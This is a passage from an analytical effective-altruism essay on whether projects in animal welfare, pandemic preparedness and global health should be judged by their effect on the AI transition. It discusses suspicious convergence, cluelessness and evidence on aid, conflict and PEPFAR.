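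They apply it to the pledges that food companies make to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If AI transforms the economy, such a pledge could lapse in many ways. For example, the company might disappear, or people might stop eating eggs. An existing estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that the pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The researchers redrew the curve to allow for AI and got a median of 9 years. If relevance declines at a steady rate, this raises the yearly relevance discount from about 2% to about 7%. A pledge that helps the same number of hens every year then keeps only about a quarter of its value. The researchers call their curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they are fairly confident that advocates should apply some discount like it.

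One reader objected that "roughly zero" goes too far. He sketched six possible worlds in 2050, and in three of them McDonald's still exists and has no obvious reason to drop its cage-free policy. In one, AI has changed the world radically but people still like cheap burgers. In another, AI has turned out more like the internet, and in the third, AGI hasn't arrived. One of the researchers replied that he wasn't claiming the pledges would certainly fail, only that nobody should assume they would keep their value. He added that companies already treat a 40% rise in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon their pledges, and that if robots ran the restaurants, there would probably be something more profitable than cages, which might be even crueller.

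The objection is right that a pledge with a 30% chance of surviving the shift should keep 30% of its later value. But the rule makes more sense as a demand for reasons to expect survival, because without one nobody knows whether the chance is 30% or 1%. The researchers do describe things that might persist. For example, parts of American law seem unusually likely to survive, and an instruction to the government to buy surplus farm products could keep farms running after people had stopped wanting the meat. They also make an exception for flexible capacity, which people can redirect once they see what has changed. The pandemic charity fits this exception better if it teaches officials to act on uncertain warnings than if it teaches them which masks to stockpile.

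The discount can reverse a choice between projects even when nobody knows the exact rate. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near-term* compares research on wild animal welfare, which pays off slowly, with stunning shrimp before slaughter, which pays off quickly. As an invented example, suppose the research pays off in fifteen years, the stunning pays off in two, and each year of delay reduces the expected benefit by 10%. The research keeps 21% of its value and the stunning 81%, so the research has to look almost four times as good before discounting to match the stunning. The essay adds that large funders might still keep a little money in the research, because the field would be hard to restart if it closed down. That would be a serious loss even if there were only a 10% chance of the field's methods staying relevant for twenty years.

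### Helping or harming

An effect that arrives and lasts can still be harmful. In 2013, Beckstead suggested that improving people's computers has much bigger ripple effects than hospice care. He now seems right about the size of the effects, but faster computers also help companies build more powerful AI, so it is unclear whether the effects are good or bad overall. Shulman, who lists computations per dollar as one measure of technological progress, considers the net effect of general technological progress ambiguous because it makes humanity richer and more capable but also brings dangerous technologies sooner.

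The same problem affects any project that raises people's general capacity. Beckstead's talk proposed four broad goals: better coordination, better motives, more information, and more capable individuals. He recognised that more capable and better-informed people can also do more dangerous things, but thought better coordination and motives carried less of this risk. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik supports improving coordination and motives but doubts the other two goals. Of Shulman's proxies, he is fairly confident only about wisdom, international peace and the quality of institutions.

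Greaves and Tarsney couldn't settle whether economic growth is good on balance. Beckstead is more optimistic, because richer societies tend to be more tolerant and cooperative and faster technology also brings countermeasures sooner. Tomasik agrees about tolerance but thinks the overall balance is still unresolved. The pandemic charity mostly improves coordination, so its effect is less in dispute. But a government that has learned to move fast might use that ability to rush out AI systems.

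Uncertainty about whether an effect helps or harms reduces its expected benefit more than it seems to. Suppose an effect on AI has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100, or 10 units, a tenth of what it would be if the effect were certain to help. The same odds reduce the 320 lives from the five separate paths above to 32. For the effect on AI to match the 200 lives saved directly, the adviser would have to be about 81% sure that it helps. If the harm would be a quarter larger than the good, 55/45 odds make the expected effect negative.

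Adding paths doesn't solve this. Wiblin complains that people who call their work broad or robust usually ignore the uncertainty about whether the later parts of the chain are good. A plan may improve forecasting in many ways, but if better forecasting is harmful, they all do harm. Similarly, all five of the charity's paths make governments better at acting quickly, so if acting quickly makes the AI transition worse, having five increases the damage.

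### Whether the unknowns cancel out

If we judge a project by its known effects and assume the rest cancel out, the next effect we notice can reverse our verdict. The assumption is common, on the grounds that effects nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad. Tomasik once believed this, and later wrote a dialogue in which his younger self makes the same assumption after each new consideration. Safer seat belts prevent injuries, so they seem good. But the people they save will eat thousands of chickens and fish, so perhaps seat belts are bad. Safer cars also encourage driving, which means more car parks and less land for wild animals that would have lived short lives and died painfully, so perhaps seat belts are good after all. More driving also worsens climate change, which may make politics less stable.

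Philosophers have tried to say when the assumption is safe. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates simple from complex cases. In a simple case, there is no reason to expect the unknown effects of one option to be better than those of another. For example, conceiving a child on one day instead of the next will change who lives centuries from now, but nobody can say whether for better or worse. Greaves argues that indifference is reasonable in simple cases. In a complex case, there are real arguments on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

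Even if the distinction is only one of degree, the charity's effect on AI is towards the complex end, because there are reasons to think competent governments would make the transition safer and reasons to think they would speed it up. The claim that these reasons balance exactly would need its own support. *Are GiveWell top charities too speculative* raises the same concern about bednets, that if long-term effects matter so much, it is hard to justify simply assuming they cancel.

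The adviser also can't use cancellation selectively. If unknown effects on AI cancel out, the middle term of the accounting formula is zero and only the direct benefits remain. If they don't, the adviser has to consider the harmful ones as seriously as the helpful ones.

Tomasik suggests using the considerations already found to learn about the unknown ones. In his example, a boy called Andrew discovers five considerations about donating blood over the years and scores each by how strongly it favours donating: +3 for the lives it saves, −5 for the environmental damage done by the people it saves, −2 for the animals they harm, +10 for the wild-animal suffering that human activity prevents, and −1 for his time. The average is +1, but this is very weak evidence that the next consideration will also favour donating, because the standard error, which measures how far the average could be off by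 chance, is 2.6. A hundred considerations with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.6.

The adviser could apply this method to the pandemic charity by scoring every known reason its training might help or harm the AI transition. Tomasik warns that the result depends partly on how one divides the reasons, since Andrew could have split the +10 into a +2 for vertebrates and a +8 for invertebrates. The method also assumes that new considerations will resemble old ones, but the most important discoveries may be those that change how we interpret everything already on the list.

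## Suspicious convergence

An adviser can only score the reasons that somebody has thought of, and a person who already likes the pandemic charity will probably think of more in its favour. Suppose the adviser recommended it for years because it prevents deaths in pandemics, then came to believe that AI matters most, looked at the charity again, and concluded that it was also an excellent way to improve the AI transition. That could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.

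When people in effective altruism mention suspicious convergence, they usually have in mind an essay by Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in the movement. It begins with an imaginary conversation in which Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor answers that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Eleanor doubts him because one project is rarely the best by two different measures, and because Oliver's love of opera would explain his answer whether or not it was true.

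### How often one option wins twice

Lewis pictures every option as a point on a chart, with scores on one measure along the bottom and scores on another up the side. With what he calls no convergence, the two measures are unrelated, and the best option on one measure is no more likely than any other option to be best on the second. With strong convergence, the points form a straight line and the same option is always best on both. Most real pairs of measures show weak convergence, so a good score on one is some evidence of a good score on the other. Lewis thinks cause areas are related in this way, since what reduces global poverty is broadly good for the far future.

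Even so, a double win is unlikely under weak convergence, partly because there are trade-offs at the extremes. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Similarly, a charity that wants the lowest possible cost per bednet might hand out the nets itself, and the health ministry would then learn nothing from the work.

Even without trade-offs, chance can make the top scorer on one measure different from the top scorer on a related one. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Perhaps ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Because there are so few of them, they will probably all be fairly ordinary in conscientiousness. But around 500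 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and one of those may well be two above average in conscientiousness. That person's combined score is five, compared with about four for someone in the first group. So the richest person isn't the most intelligent, even though more intelligence always increases wealth.

The same arithmetic applies to charities. Suppose a donor has 100 projects to choose from, each with one score for direct benefit and another for its effect on the AI transition. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The writer Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, puts the expected best of 100 such scores at 2.51 standard deviations above average. The project with the largest direct benefit should therefore score about 0.5 × 2.51, or 1.25, standard deviations above average for its effect on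 AI. That would place it around eleventh on the AI list, where the top project scores about 2.5. The chance that one project tops both lists is roughly 10%, compared with 1% if the scores were unrelated. A donor who claims that the project with the largest direct benefit is also the best for AI would therefore be wrong about nine times out of ten.

Lewis gives a similar example, and his general point holds, but he uses the wrong statistic. He writes that if the R-squared between two measures is 0.5, a score four standard deviations above the mean on one gives an expected score two standard deviations above the mean on the other. That is true of a correlation of 0.5. R-squared is the square of the correlation, so an R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71 and an expected score about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

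How much a gap of 1.25 standard deviations matters depends on how unequal the projects are. Impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning a few projects do far more good than all the others. If each extra standard deviation doubles a project's effect on AI, the AI winner typically has about 2.4 times the effect of the direct-benefit winner. If each one multiplies the effect by ten, the AI winner typically has 18 times the effect. The ratio of their average effects is smaller in that case, about four, because the direct-benefit winner occasionally has a very high AI score too, which raises its average a great deal. Even at a factor of four, funding the direct-benefit winner gives up three quarters of the effect the grant could have had on AI.

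Lewis lists three conditions that make a double win less surprising. One is a small number of options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, the opera would win on almost any measure. Another is a strong correlation. Gwern's simulations show how these two conditions interact:

| Number of options | Correlation needed for an even chance of a double win |
|---|---|
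| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

The remaining condition is heavy tails, a point Lewis got from Owen Cotton-Barratt. When scores are very spread out, the best option on one measure may be so far ahead that no other option is close enough to overtake it on a second measure. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* adds that extremes sometimes coincide even when ordinary scores don't. For example, stock market sectors mostly move separately in normal times but crash together in a crisis. If an exceptional founder makes a charity superb at everything, the best charities might also score highest on several measures at once, and a correlation calculated from ordinary charities would not show this.

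### The best total

A donor who cares about both measures doesn't need a project that ranks first on each. Gwern warns that anyone who insists on a candidate being top on several traits will usually reject the best all-round candidate, who may be top on none. If the donor in the example gives the two scores equal weight, the project with the highest total should score about 2.2 on each. The winner of either list has a lower total, with about 2.5 on that list and 1.25 on the other. So the adviser could recommend the pandemic charity without claiming that it is the best for either pandemics or AI.

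But the adviser said "chiefly", so suppose a standard deviation of effect on AI is worth nine times as much as a standard deviation of direct benefit. The project with the highest total should then score about 2.5 for AI and only about 1.4 for direct benefit. A donor who believes AI matters that much should expect to choose a project that is clearly worse on direct benefit than the old favourite. If the old favourite wins again, the donor has either been lucky or reasoned badly.

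### Signs of bias

Eleanor can't refute Oliver by showing that he loves opera, because a biased person can still be right and offer sound arguments. But Lewis thinks she should discount what Oliver tells her, as she would if she asked a Christian apologist whether God exists. The apologist may give good arguments, but has probably chosen the ones that favour one side, so a listener who judges only those arguments will end up too confident. Sometimes the likely bias is so large that listening isn't worth the time. More often, Lewis recommends continuing the conversation, because Eleanor may be wrong about Oliver, and even a partisan can tell her things she didn't know.

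Accusing Oliver directly seldom helps. He can reply that Eleanor is prejudiced against opera, or that he took it up only after deciding it was best for human welfare, a claim she can't check. Looking at how he reasons is more useful, and Lewis describes several warning signs.

One sign of suspicious convergence is a new belief that doesn't change what a person does. Someone who becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously should probably give to different charities or consider a different job. If only their reasons change, they may be using the new belief to justify what they were already doing. Lewis gives the example of people who chose a career before they had heard of effective altruism, then joined the movement and concluded that their existing career was the best one for them.

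Lewis also describes motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry as soon as it reaches the answer one wanted. Someone who works on global poverty might argue that helping poor people has good effects on the far future, and that trying to improve the far future directly is too speculative. The argument usually ends there. But the effects of poverty relief on the far future are speculative too, and the speaker hasn't shown that they are less so or compared poverty relief with other indirect ways of helping the future. Lewis finds it telling that the people who consider poverty relief the best indirect route almost all worked on poverty already. Animal advocates have redescribed their own work in a similar way, and a charity that does this may also be looking for money. Lewis admits that he used to make such arguments for global poverty.

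Lewis's most useful test compares charities within a single cause area. If animal charities are valuable mainly because they improve the far future, a donor should choose the ones that improve it most. Those will probably not be the charities that help the most animals today, because the two effects are only weakly related. Yet Lewis found that people who defended animal work for the sake of the far future usually recommended the same charities as before. He calls this a recursion because the problem of one option seeming best on two different measures appears again, this time among the charities within a cause.

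### The test on a global health fund

Suppose a fund divides its money equally between bednets, medicine to prevent malaria, vitamin A supplements and payments to parents who have their children vaccinated. It chose these because each saves a life for a few thousand dollars. Its manager now says the programmes are valuable mainly because healthier societies will cope better with AI. By Lewis's test, the manager should be able to say which of the four does the most for the AI transition, and should probably be moving money towards it.

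Bednet programmes mainly save children under five. Those children will still be under fifteen in ten years, so if the AI transition comes by then, they can't do much to influence it. Any effect on AI would have to come through adults, such as parents with more time and money, or officials who learned something from running the programme. Location would also matter, because some governments will have more say over AI than others. Two bednet programmes with the same cost per life saved could therefore differ greatly in their effect on AI, and a fund focused chiefly on AI would choose between them on that basis.

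The manager should also look again at projects the fund turned down. On GiveWell's figures, a million dollars of vitamin A supplements saves about 285 lives. If those lives are only a tenth of the grant's value, its effect on AI is worth another 2,565 lives, for a total of 2,850. Suppose the fund once rejected a scheme to train district health officials because it would save only 60 lives per million dollars. To match the supplements, the training's effect on AI would have to be worth 2,790 lives, 9% more than the supplements' effect. The shortfall of 225 lives was a good reason to reject the scheme when the fund counted only lives saved, but it hardly matters once effects on AI are included. It would be odd if training officials didn't do at least 9% more for a government's handling of AI than handing out supplements does.

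A fund can have good reasons to keep its portfolio unchanged. One is Beckstead's view that indirect benefits tend to rise in proportion to direct ones. If that holds across the four programmes and the rejected ones, the old ranking is also right for AI. But it is hard to see why it would hold when some projects would affect the AI transition through infants and others through officials.

The manager might instead say that nobody can tell which programme helps most with AI, so the fund may as well keep its current list. That is reasonable for a while, but a fund that believed nine tenths of its value came through AI would surely pay somebody to find out which programmes helped most. Or the manager may say that the fund promised its donors it would save children's lives, which is a good reason to change nothing and doesn't depend on AI.

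### What defenders can say

The test casts the most doubt on claims that a project is best. Many people claim only that their project is also good for something else, which is much less suspicious. Lewis, for example, would be wary of anyone who called veganism the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. But someone could plausibly say that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, somewhat worse for taste, and best overall.

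One of Lewis's readers pointed out that "vegan diets" is a large class, so the best diet for animals and the best diet for the environment could be two different vegan diets. Similarly, the best project for pandemics and the best project for AI might both be in biosecurity but be different projects. This argument defends choosing biosecurity for both purposes, but not funding the same charity for both. Lewis accepted that the argument had some force, though he thought a minority of all possible diets shouldn't keep including the best diet on so many unrelated measures.

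An individual also has far fewer options than the whole field. A 50-year-old virologist who has decided to work on AI might have only three realistic jobs to choose from, in which case a correlation of 0.43 gives an even chance that the same job is best for pandemics and for AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay that criticises the movement's turn towards AI, suggests that someone's talent and drive for animal work may make it the better choice for them. Lewis recognises that personal fit and the drawbacks of changing careers matter, but he is "fairly confident" that his own decision to stay in medicine wasn't based on the merits. This defence is much weaker for a large donor, who can fund almost anybody.

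Some people sound biased because their work involves arguing for one side. A reader who was running the charity Giving What We Can told Lewis that organisers often asked her to argue for prioritising global poverty in debates, although she was deeply unsure which cause was best. Her audience could easily have mistaken her deliberate advocacy for rationalisation. But she also thought that people who keep defending one view tend to come to believe it, which would make such advocacy a source of bias.

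Others dispute how rare double wins are. One critic of Lewis's essay pointed out that a leading climate charity also seems to be among the best for reducing air pollution. A researcher on climate giving replied that the two goals overlap only partly. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but only halves greenhouse emissions, and removing sulphur from diesel helps people's lungs but does little for the climate. Similarly, somebody developing meat substitutes to reduce animal suffering would probably start with chicken, while somebody worried about the climate would start with beef. Work on one goal therefore has some value for the other, but the overlap is too small to make the same project best for both.

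The critic agreed about that, but argued that when a project has good evidence behind it on one or two measures, and every option for some other goal is highly speculative, the proven project may be the best bet for that goal too. Lewis allows for this in a footnote. A proxy is worth using if it correlates better with the truth than direct estimates do. Suppose people's guesses about which of the 100 projects most helps with AI have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, while well-measured direct benefit has a correlation of 0.3. A donor who follows the guesses can expect a project about 0.25 standard deviations above average for AI, while one who picks the project with the largest direct benefit can expect about 0.75.

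That is the best reply to Lewis, because it gives a donor who accepts that AI matters most a reason to change nothing. But it depends on the 0.3, which the critic supports with general considerations, such as that richer countries are more stable and that charities learn faster when they can measure their results. It also doesn't help an adviser who claims to know why the pandemic charity in particular is good for the AI transition. If the adviser's guesses are worth less than a table of direct benefits, the donor should use the table and ignore the adviser's story about officials.

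### When every road leads to AI

Lewis took his examples from global poverty, animal welfare, life extension and veganism. He wrote that he couldn't think of good ones among causes concerned with the far future, and that his own bias might be why. Other people have found examples there. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on an effective altruism conference in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. He wrote that, at the risk of overgeneralising, "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had a similar worry about the forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it partly to persuade people to fund AI safety research, and its arguments seemed to lead to that conclusion wherever they began.

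*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* replied to Matthews a few months later. It reports that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, and that computer scientists were slower to agree. Most of the early worriers saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one, so their concern left them anxious rather than heroic. Nearly all the worried people the author knew had first expected to do a lot of good in another area, such as poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI to make their skills feel useful.

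These recollections from someone inside the movement are weak evidence, but they make the crudest version of the charge less likely. The last one resembles a test that Lewis proposes, which looks at which way people move between causes. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to the far future than the other way, which might suggest that the arguments for the far future are better. But he noted that most people hear about global poverty first, so anyone who could be persuaded by either cause will usually start there and can only move in one direction. A better test would compare people who heard the arguments about AI first with people who heard those about malaria first. If each group mostly favours the cause it heard about first, at least one group is biased.

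*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* also argues that the charge would fail even if its facts were right, because a critic who dismisses computer scientists as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant about computers leaves nobody whose opinion can count. This is a fair point about whether AI is dangerous, but it is less convincing about what to do. A reader pointed out in the comments that people might trust computer scientists about the danger and still wonder why the answer was more computer science instead of political lobbying, for example. Another reader observed that experts in every field think their field is important, so hearing it from one more group tells an outsider very little.

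An outsider would learn more from a record of being right. Lewis suggests checking whether insiders anticipate where other people's opinions later move, because expertise should help them do that and bias shouldn't. *The AI people have been right a lot* makes this kind of case for AI advocates, and Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress also favours those who expected fast progress. But being right about the speed of AI doesn't show that someone knows how to make it safer. Readers of the first essay disagreed about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. One saw real progress, while another asked whether the AI safety movement had made much difference, since AI companies had commercial reasons to do the work anyway.

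Another reason for suspicion is that AI advocates choose the measure by which they judge other causes. They ask what pandemic work, public reasoning, and animal welfare each do for AI, and in each case they may conclude that the effect on AI is the main one, largely because that is the effect they chose to look for. A malaria researcher could just as well ask what AI safety does for malaria. The advocate can defend the choice by showing that far more is at stake in the AI transition, but that requires the estimates of probability and value from earlier sections, and finding another connection to AI doesn't strengthen those estimates.

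*The soul of EA is in trouble* makes a related complaint about 80,000 Hours' move from comparing causes to concentrating on AI. Defenders say the move is only more honest, because the movement had always judged its recruitment partly by how many people went into AI careers. The essay calls that reply "question-begging", because the purpose of comparing causes was to find out what does the most good, and the answer might not have been AI.

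The essay also shows how Lewis's recursion test would apply to AI work. If people chose AI because it could cause a catastrophe, they should choose their projects within AI by how much they reduce that risk. But the essay reports that, to gain credibility, some organisations with roots in effective altruism now work on more ordinary questions, such as the burden regulation puts on companies that build on other companies' AI models. They may be right that this will give them influence later. The essay recommends that people who work on AI regularly look at something certain and terrible, such as factory farming, and explain why their own project matters more. Somebody writing about regulatory burdens would need several uncertain steps to connect that work to the transition, as the pandemic charity does.

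## Global health and development

The manager of the global health fund can't say which of its programmes does most for AI without first explaining how any of them could affect AI at all. Supporters of this kind of work have suggested four routes:

- Healthier and better-off people have fewer grievances and trust their governments more. There is less unrest, so governments have more attention to spare for AI. Treatment can restore someone's health within months, and unrest might fall within a few years.
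- Healthier workers earn more and pay more tax. Their government can then afford specialists who understand AI, and the country gets a say in international rules. This probably takes decades.
- Children who would have died, or done badly at school because they were ill, grow up to become researchers or officials. For a newborn, that takes at least 25 years.
- People in a country that receives aid come to think better of the donor, and their government becomes readier to cooperate with it, on AI as well as other things. Public opinion can change within a year, but a treaty takes longer.

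Every route by which global health work could affect the AI transition starts in a poor country, while most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Studies of health aid measure riots, incomes and public opinion, which are only distantly connected to any decision about AI.

### The case from general progress

In the 2013 post on flow-through effects, GiveWell's Karnofsky argued that economic development and "general human empowerment" mostly lead to further good. He noted that life has improved in nearly every measurable way since the industrial revolution, and that rich countries do better than poor ones on almost every measure. Many of the harms people feared from technology had also been limited. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century and then fell, and automation hadn't caused mass unemployment. Karnofsky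 allowed that the world might face less risk of global catastrophe if it had never industrialised, but thought that, given where the world is now, faster development looked safer than slower. He admitted that GiveWell had done much less research on this than it would have liked.

Toby Ord replied that these correlations didn't show that wealth was the cause, and that attempts to raise growth in poor countries had been the main failure in the history of aid, while health programmes had succeeded massively. Karnofsky thought the record on growth was inconclusive, because aid tends to go to the countries with the most obstacles to growth, but he agreed that the evidence for health was stronger. This is a problem for the argument that aid affects the AI transition through tax revenue and AI specialists, because that argument depends on economic growth as well as better health.

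Karnofsky also suggested that bednets could conceivably be the best way to improve women's education. Beckstead doubted that such indirect approaches are often the best way to achieve specific goals. He thought, for example, that funding a random handful of proposals from people worried about publication bias (journals' preference for striking results) would surely be a better way to fix it. He found the idea more plausible for broader goals. He was sceptical that bednets could be the best way to reduce global catastrophic risk, but could imagine them being the best way to improve the future in general. Improving the AI transition is closer to a specific goal, since plenty of people have proposals for it. So by Beckstead's reasoning, bednets are more plausible as a way to improve the future in general than as a way to improve the AI transition.

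The call recorded that August, *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, was largely about whether anyone could find out the long-run effects of reducing poverty. Christiano said that people understood very little about them and wanted more research. Another participant suggested that GiveWell stop refining its estimate of deaths prevented per dollar and study how lower infant mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed the question was important but expected to make little progress on it. GiveWell had already looked at how child mortality affects birth rates and economic growth, and the studies had never been good enough to make it drop a charity.

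Shulman argued that different measures of progress favour different programmes. Spending on drug research rises with the size of the world economy, while peace and good institutions tend to correlate with income per person. A programme that mainly prevents deaths adds people, while one that gives children vitamins or deworming tablets may do more to raise income per person. Families may also have fewer children once more of them survive, so even the effect on population is uncertain. Wiblin proposed paying half a dozen people to study such questions for a couple of years, although he thought they would more likely than not produce few concrete recommendations.

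Karnofsky was optimistic because he thought most of the progress behind humanity's current prospects came from people who weren't aiming at the far future. They did something useful very well, and it had good effects that nobody foresaw. This is a reasonable argument for funding excellent bednet programmes. But he also applied it to work on factory farming, and it would apply to an excellent programme in almost any field, so it gives no particular reason to expect the benefits to come through AI.

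More recently, some effective altruists have used ripple effects to argue for global health over animal welfare. The gains from saving a person's life may compound as economic growth does, whereas a hen spared a cage can't pass the benefit on. They therefore see global health as the more reliable way to build humanity's general capacity. But gains that compound over generations are of little use if AI soon fixes the world's values in place. Proponents recognise this, and suggest that health work would have much chance of affecting such a moment only if combined with a search for exceptionally talented young people.

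### Unrest and health

The most careful evidence that health programmes make societies steadier comes from HIV treatment in Africa. Berlanda, Cervellati and colleagues (2024), in *Medication against conflict*, studied 50 countries from 1990 to 2017. Simply comparing countries could mislead, because a competent government may be better at both distributing drugs and keeping the peace. So they predicted how much treatment each country would get from two things that its government's later performance couldn't affect: the share of people with HIV in 2001, before the drugs were widely available in Africa, and the falling world price of the drugs. If treatment reduces unrest, then as the drug price fell, unrest should have fallen more in countries where a larger share of people had HIV.

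Berlanda and colleagues estimate that the spread of HIV treatment reduced protests, riots, strikes and similar events by about 10%, and they found a similar pattern among 170 regions within 18 countries. Treatment had no effect on civil war. Where treatment expanded, people trusted parliament and local government more. They also approved more of how the government handled HIV, basic health care and the economy, but not education. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the treatment was responsible.

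The method can still give a wrong answer if something else changed in high-HIV countries just as prices fell. The study accounts for steady trends, but a sudden change would be harder to separate from the effect of the price drop. Fewer protests also aren't always better. If a government were about to give an AI system sweeping powers, a large protest might be the best outcome.

Bednets might also reduce conflict. VoxEU's *How health interventions can address ill health and also prevent conflict*, a column on the HIV research, cites findings that malaria outbreaks increase conflict in Africa. This effect would come much sooner than any that depends on the children protected by bednets growing up.

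Cuts in aid provide another test. In January 2025, the US government suddenly suspended the work of its aid agency, USAID, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Africa. Rohner and Sunde, who also worked on the HIV study, and their colleagues found in *Aiding peace or conflict?* (2026) that conflict then rose sharply in the places that had received the most support. Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026), a summary from another author's university, reports that the study compared 870 regions and that conflict events rose by 12.3% in those that had relied heavily on USAID. Conflict trends in these regions and the others had been similar for the 11 months before the cuts.

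Other comparisons found smaller effects. *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) compared 44 countries month by month. In those more dependent on aid, battles soon rose by 12%, and militia attacks on civilians rose by 10–14% some months later. The paper detected no change in overall conflict. Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* extended the analysis to the end of 2025 and found that conflict rose by roughly 5%, both across countries and across more than 700 regions.

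Estimates for conflict as a whole therefore range from nothing detectable to 12%. A donor can't use even the highest to predict what a new health grant would do, because USAID also paid for food, schooling and jobs. Suddenly losing support that people depend on is also different from never having had it, so an extra dollar of aid may reduce conflict less than losing a dollar increases it. Kraus, in *New study*, adds that badly managed aid can make violence worse. A well-known 2014 paper by Nunn and Qian found that American food aid increased conflict, although, as the Center for Global Development explains, a later replication argued that the result depended on fragile statistical choices.

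### What aid does for the donor's reputation

Claims about goodwill usually concern PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV that began in 2003 and has spent more than $100 billion. *PEPFAR 20 Years of Progress, Partnership, and Impact* (Daschle and Frist, 2023) reports that approval of US leadership rises with PEPFAR funding. Its evidence is a chart that plots each country's funding per person against Gallup polls from 2007 to 2021, with a trend line. The report describes no attempt to adjust for other differences between countries, so the same trend could appear if the United States had given more to countries that already liked it. Gilead and Merck, which sell HIV drugs, funded the report.

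The other figures have the same weakness. *Malaria control adds to the evidence for health aid effectiveness* cites Pew surveys in which close to 90% of people in Ghana and Kenya, both large recipients of health aid, viewed the United States favourably. *Health diplomacy* cites a rise in support for the United States in Indonesia from 36% to 60% after American relief for the tsunami. This is at least a change over time, but without a similar country that got no relief, nobody can tell how much of the rise the relief caused. *Paying It Forward*, which looks at donated vaccines, concludes from earlier research that the link between aid and American standing "remains unclear". It proposes that people who receive donated vaccines become more willing to support vaccine aid to other countries, which would be a useful habit of cooperation but one limited to vaccines.

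Even if health aid earns the United States real goodwill, that goodwill might not help with the AI transition. The Bush Center's *Two Minute Take PEPFAR Update* recommends PEPFAR partly because Russia and China are competing with the United States for influence in Africa. If a good transition depends on an agreement between the United States and China, gaining influence over China in Africa could make that agreement harder to reach.

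Supporters also say that aid builds up health services. Officials credit PEPFAR with training 340,000 health workers, according to *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*. But the Center for Global Development has pointed out that the 2025 aid freeze revealed how heavily African health systems relied on outside money.

### How old the children will be

The route through talent is the easiest to check against the forecasts, because it only takes subtraction.

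| Person helped in 2026 | Age in 2028 | Age in 2035 | Age in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn who sleeps under a bednet | 2 | 9 | 24 |
| 12-year-old who takes deworming tablets | 14 | 21 | 36 |
| 30-year-old who starts HIV treatment | 32 | 39 | 54 |

The newborn is too young to influence an early transition. Even in 2050, the median date for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, she will only just have left university. Her skills could matter if the transition comes late or lasts for decades after AGI arrives.

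Suppose a million dollars of bednets saves 200 small children. One in a thousand of them eventually gets a job with influence over AI, and there is a 15% chance that the important choices are still open by then. The grant produces, on average, 200 × 0.001 × 0.15, or 0.03 people who influence those choices. Now suppose the same million pays for 40 university scholarships in the same countries. One student in 20 gets such a job within ten years, with a 50% chance that the choices are still open, so the grant produces one such person on average. These odds are invented, but the comparison would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 for the bednets to do as well. A donor who wants more talented people working on AI would do better to help people who are already adults, or nearly.

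Some health programmes do help adults. Daschle and Frist cite research in South Africa in which 90% of patients could return to work after starting HIV treatment. Such programmes keep some teachers and civil servants alive, and these people can use their skills straight away. Bednets help adults too, because parents miss less work when their children don't get malaria. So the timing problem is much less serious for the route through stability, which also has better evidence behind it.

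### Health work on its own terms

People who run health programmes can reasonably answer that they don't need to judge their work by its effect on the AI transition. A bednet protects a child this year whichever AI forecast is right. The benefits are also large, and researchers can estimate them from records of deaths. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR’s Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* associates PEPFAR with a 38% fall in child mortality and a 23% fall in deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2022. These estimates have problems, since the countries that received PEPFAR money started with about four times the maternal mortality of the comparison countries. But they are estimates of deaths, which the programme set out to reduce.

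The measured indirect effects of aid look small beside its direct effects. The Center for Global Development estimates that there were roughly 1,000 extra deaths from armed conflict in 2025 after the aid cuts. Its researchers had projected that the cuts would cause between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths that year, mostly through lost health care and other direct effects. The conflict deaths are 0.1–0.2% of that total. The gap may narrow, because wars can last for years and lead to more wars, but it would have to narrow a great deal before stability became the main reason to fund clinics.

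Global health work could still matter mainly for its effect on AI, if a slightly steadier world greatly improved the transition. Officials credit PEPFAR with saving 25 million lives. On the earlier assumption that a bad transition would kill all 8 billion people now alive, PEPFAR's effect on AI would match those lives only if the whole programme had raised the chance of a good transition by 0.3 percentage points. The research on riots and opinion polls doesn't come close to showing an effect that large. For someone who counts 100 trillion future people, an increase of 1 in 4 million would be enough, which is too small to detect or rule out.

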